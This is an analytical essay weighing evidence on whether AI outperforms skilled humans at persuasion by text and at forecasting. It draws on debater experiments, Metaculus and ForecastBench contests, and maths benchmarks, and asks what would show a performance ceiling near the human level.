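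*AI as Normal Technology* makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully" outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The paper adds that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, treats the predictions as already false or soon to be.

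### Persuasion

The largest comparison so far is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The first three worked as follows:

1. A participant rates a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, according to how much they agree with it.
2. Software pairs the participant with a human or an AI, without revealing which.
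3. The two exchange text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, while the persuader argues for the proposal.
4. The participant rates the proposal again.
5. The researchers compare the change with that of people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the table, the gains are in points on the 100-point scale:

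| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each lead is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. Their gain from coaching was small enough to be due to chance.

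A lead of four points on a 100-point scale is large compared with the differences among people. The coached debaters were only five points more persuasive than random members of the public. None of the 275 people tested had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

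Most of this effect had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar speeds and lengths, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, even though many of the claims were inaccurate.

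Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that people's slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but it clearly mattered here. The tie at human speed does fit their view that trained people are hard to beat in other respects. The tie doesn't establish a ceiling, because it shows only how well models from 2025 and 2026 did under those limits. If much better models also tied with the debaters, the evidence for a ceiling would be stronger.

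Strictly speaking, these results don't test the second prediction, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy proposal. The fourth experiment came closer to doing so. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

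Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, arguing that people often donate willingly. They could say the same about £1. The canvassers were also typing, whereas they usually talk to people. So the prediction about self-interest is still open, but the results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion by text.

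### Forecasting

Machines improved quickly at forecasting until they were about as good as the best people, and it is too early to know what will happen next. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February that AI could surpass its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

That spring, Metaculus compared ten of these professionals with ten leading AI forecasters on 99 questions about events in the following months. It combined each group's answers into a team forecast and scored the teams against each other, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow lead could easily be due to chance. In a similar contest in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every AI in the spring contest.

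In September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, beating hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs came first, second and fifth. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given AI a 15 percent chance of winning the cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

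The cup is weak evidence about the best humans, because the strongest forecasters don't necessarily enter. Its time horizon is also only four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Luck matters a great deal in these contests as well. One common measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Suppose an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts q. The expected error is:

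p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error, and the second is the error added by a bad forecast. If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an average error of 0.21, while one who says 0.6 has an average error of 0.22. On 50 such questions, roughly as many as a cup has, the worse forecaster would come out ahead about 22 percent of the time. Showing the difference reliably would take more than 300 questions.

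The same formula shows why there can be much room for improvement even when scores differ only slightly. Being wrong by ten percentage points on every question is a serious weakness for anyone betting money, but it raises the average error by less than 5 percent.

Comparisons with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, have a different problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of several models is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But on some questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. An entrant can do well by copying this price, which already combines many people's judgments.

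Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has a stake in the dispute, but the correlation is hard to dismiss. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the market price. This could mean that the prices are close to the best possible forecasts, or that most forecasters stayed close to the price they saw.

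Some earlier papers claimed parity after testing models on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting these results because information about the answers can leak into a model's research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far. The spring contest is the closest test of it because it compared teams. The human team narrowly won. The cup, whose questions ranged from oil prices to a virus outbreak, mostly compared individual entrants.

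### How far forecasting could improve

In a post on headroom in forecasting, Alexander estimates a chance of about 70 percent that AI will go far beyond the best humans. The main counterargument comes from a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues, in which prediction markets did only 3 to 6 percent better than simple statistical models. If all the human effort in those markets adds so little, almost all of the remaining error may be random.

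Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. Professional forecasters answering Metaculus's questions beat a guess of 50 percent by about three times as much as markets did in the sports study.

There is also evidence that ordinary forecasters were once far from the limit. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

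Alexander then makes three rough estimates of the best possible performance. They use a scale on which an average person scores 0, Metaculus's professionals about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100:

| Assumption about AI's eventual lead over the best humans | Best score | Forecast for an event that will happen |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
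| As large as the best human team's lead over earlier superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As large as a three-pawn handicap in chess | 85 | 62% |

The last column shows the average forecast such an AI would give if a market dominated by skilled people was at 50 percent. Alexander says these are guesses based on analogies, but they show that a forecaster could be far better than any human by this score while moving most forecasts only a little.

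### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can also make machines and people look equal because both get full marks. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, seven of the 666 human contestants scored 100 percent, and so did two AI systems, according to the companies that built them. Because scores can't exceed 100 percent, olympiad results would level off even if the systems kept improving. The contestants are school students, so matching the best of them doesn't show that a system matches the best mathematicians.

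Epoch AI has a test made up entirely of unsolved questions, 68 of them, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The human score therefore started at zero. One model solved two of the questions on a fixed budget, so its score of 3 percent exceeds what people had achieved on them.

Solving two open problems doesn't prove that the model is a better mathematician than any human. Mathematicians have studied some open problems for decades and have barely looked at others. A good mathematician with a few free weeks might have solved the same two. Comparing the model with people would require giving both the same problems and comparable resources.

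The other 66 problems don't show an upper limit either. A larger budget or a better model might solve some of them, and others might be beyond any existing method. The two tests show that AI can solve every problem on a hard exam for students and a few problems that nobody had solved, but they provide little evidence about problems of intermediate difficulty.

### Where machines still trail

Success at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how the result of an election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions, but the experts Alexander consulted think it is still worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones. In an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI did significantly worse when questions were conditional. Conditional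 forecasts are often more useful, because anyone choosing a policy wants to know what would happen under each option.

Results also vary by question type within standard forecasting. In the spring contest, the AI team did better than the professionals on numeric questions and worse on multiple-choice questions. There were only 21 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

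*Telling the Future* lists some causes of error that developers could probably fix. AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misuse probability or miss connections. These flaws suggest that the systems can still improve, even where they already match people.

Outside forecasting, models are still weak at some of the judgment that research requires, such as designing evaluations.

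### What a ceiling near humans would look like

Machines that match people on a test today might be at a ceiling or might be about to move ahead. The evidence for a ceiling would be much stronger if all of the following were true:

1. The test can record scores well above those of the best humans.
2. Machines improve quickly until they are about level with the best humans, then almost stop, while newer models keep improving at other tasks.
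3. Systems built in different ways stop at about the same level.
4. More computing power, time or information makes little difference.
5. Systems stop at that level even if they don't learn from human answers or copy human judgments.

The last condition is needed because a machine trained to imitate people might stop improving near human level for that reason alone. If machines stopped improving because they all lacked the same data, the limit would come from the data. No single contest can meet the second condition, which requires results over several generations of models.

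| Task | Machines compared with the best humans | Slowdown near the human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | far ahead | no |
| Go | far ahead | no |
| Persuasion by text | ahead, but level at human speed | not known |
| Standard forecasting | about level | too early to say |
| Olympiad mathematics | both have full marks | the test can't show one |
| Conditional forecasting | probably behind | not yet reached |

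No task in the table shows the full pattern, and chess and Go clearly contradict it. But both games have fixed rules and instant feedback, so they are poor guides to tasks that depend on experiments or on other people's reactions. The persuasion result is closer to ordinary life, and machines outperform people there too, but only when they can use their speed.

Forecasting is the best place to look for a performance ceiling near the human level, because the world is partly random and nobody knows how much of the error people blame on a lack of skill is due to that randomness. Alexander expects the trend to be informative within a year and decisive within two. If new models without access to market prices kept tying with professional forecasters for several years while improving at other things, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be right about forecasting.
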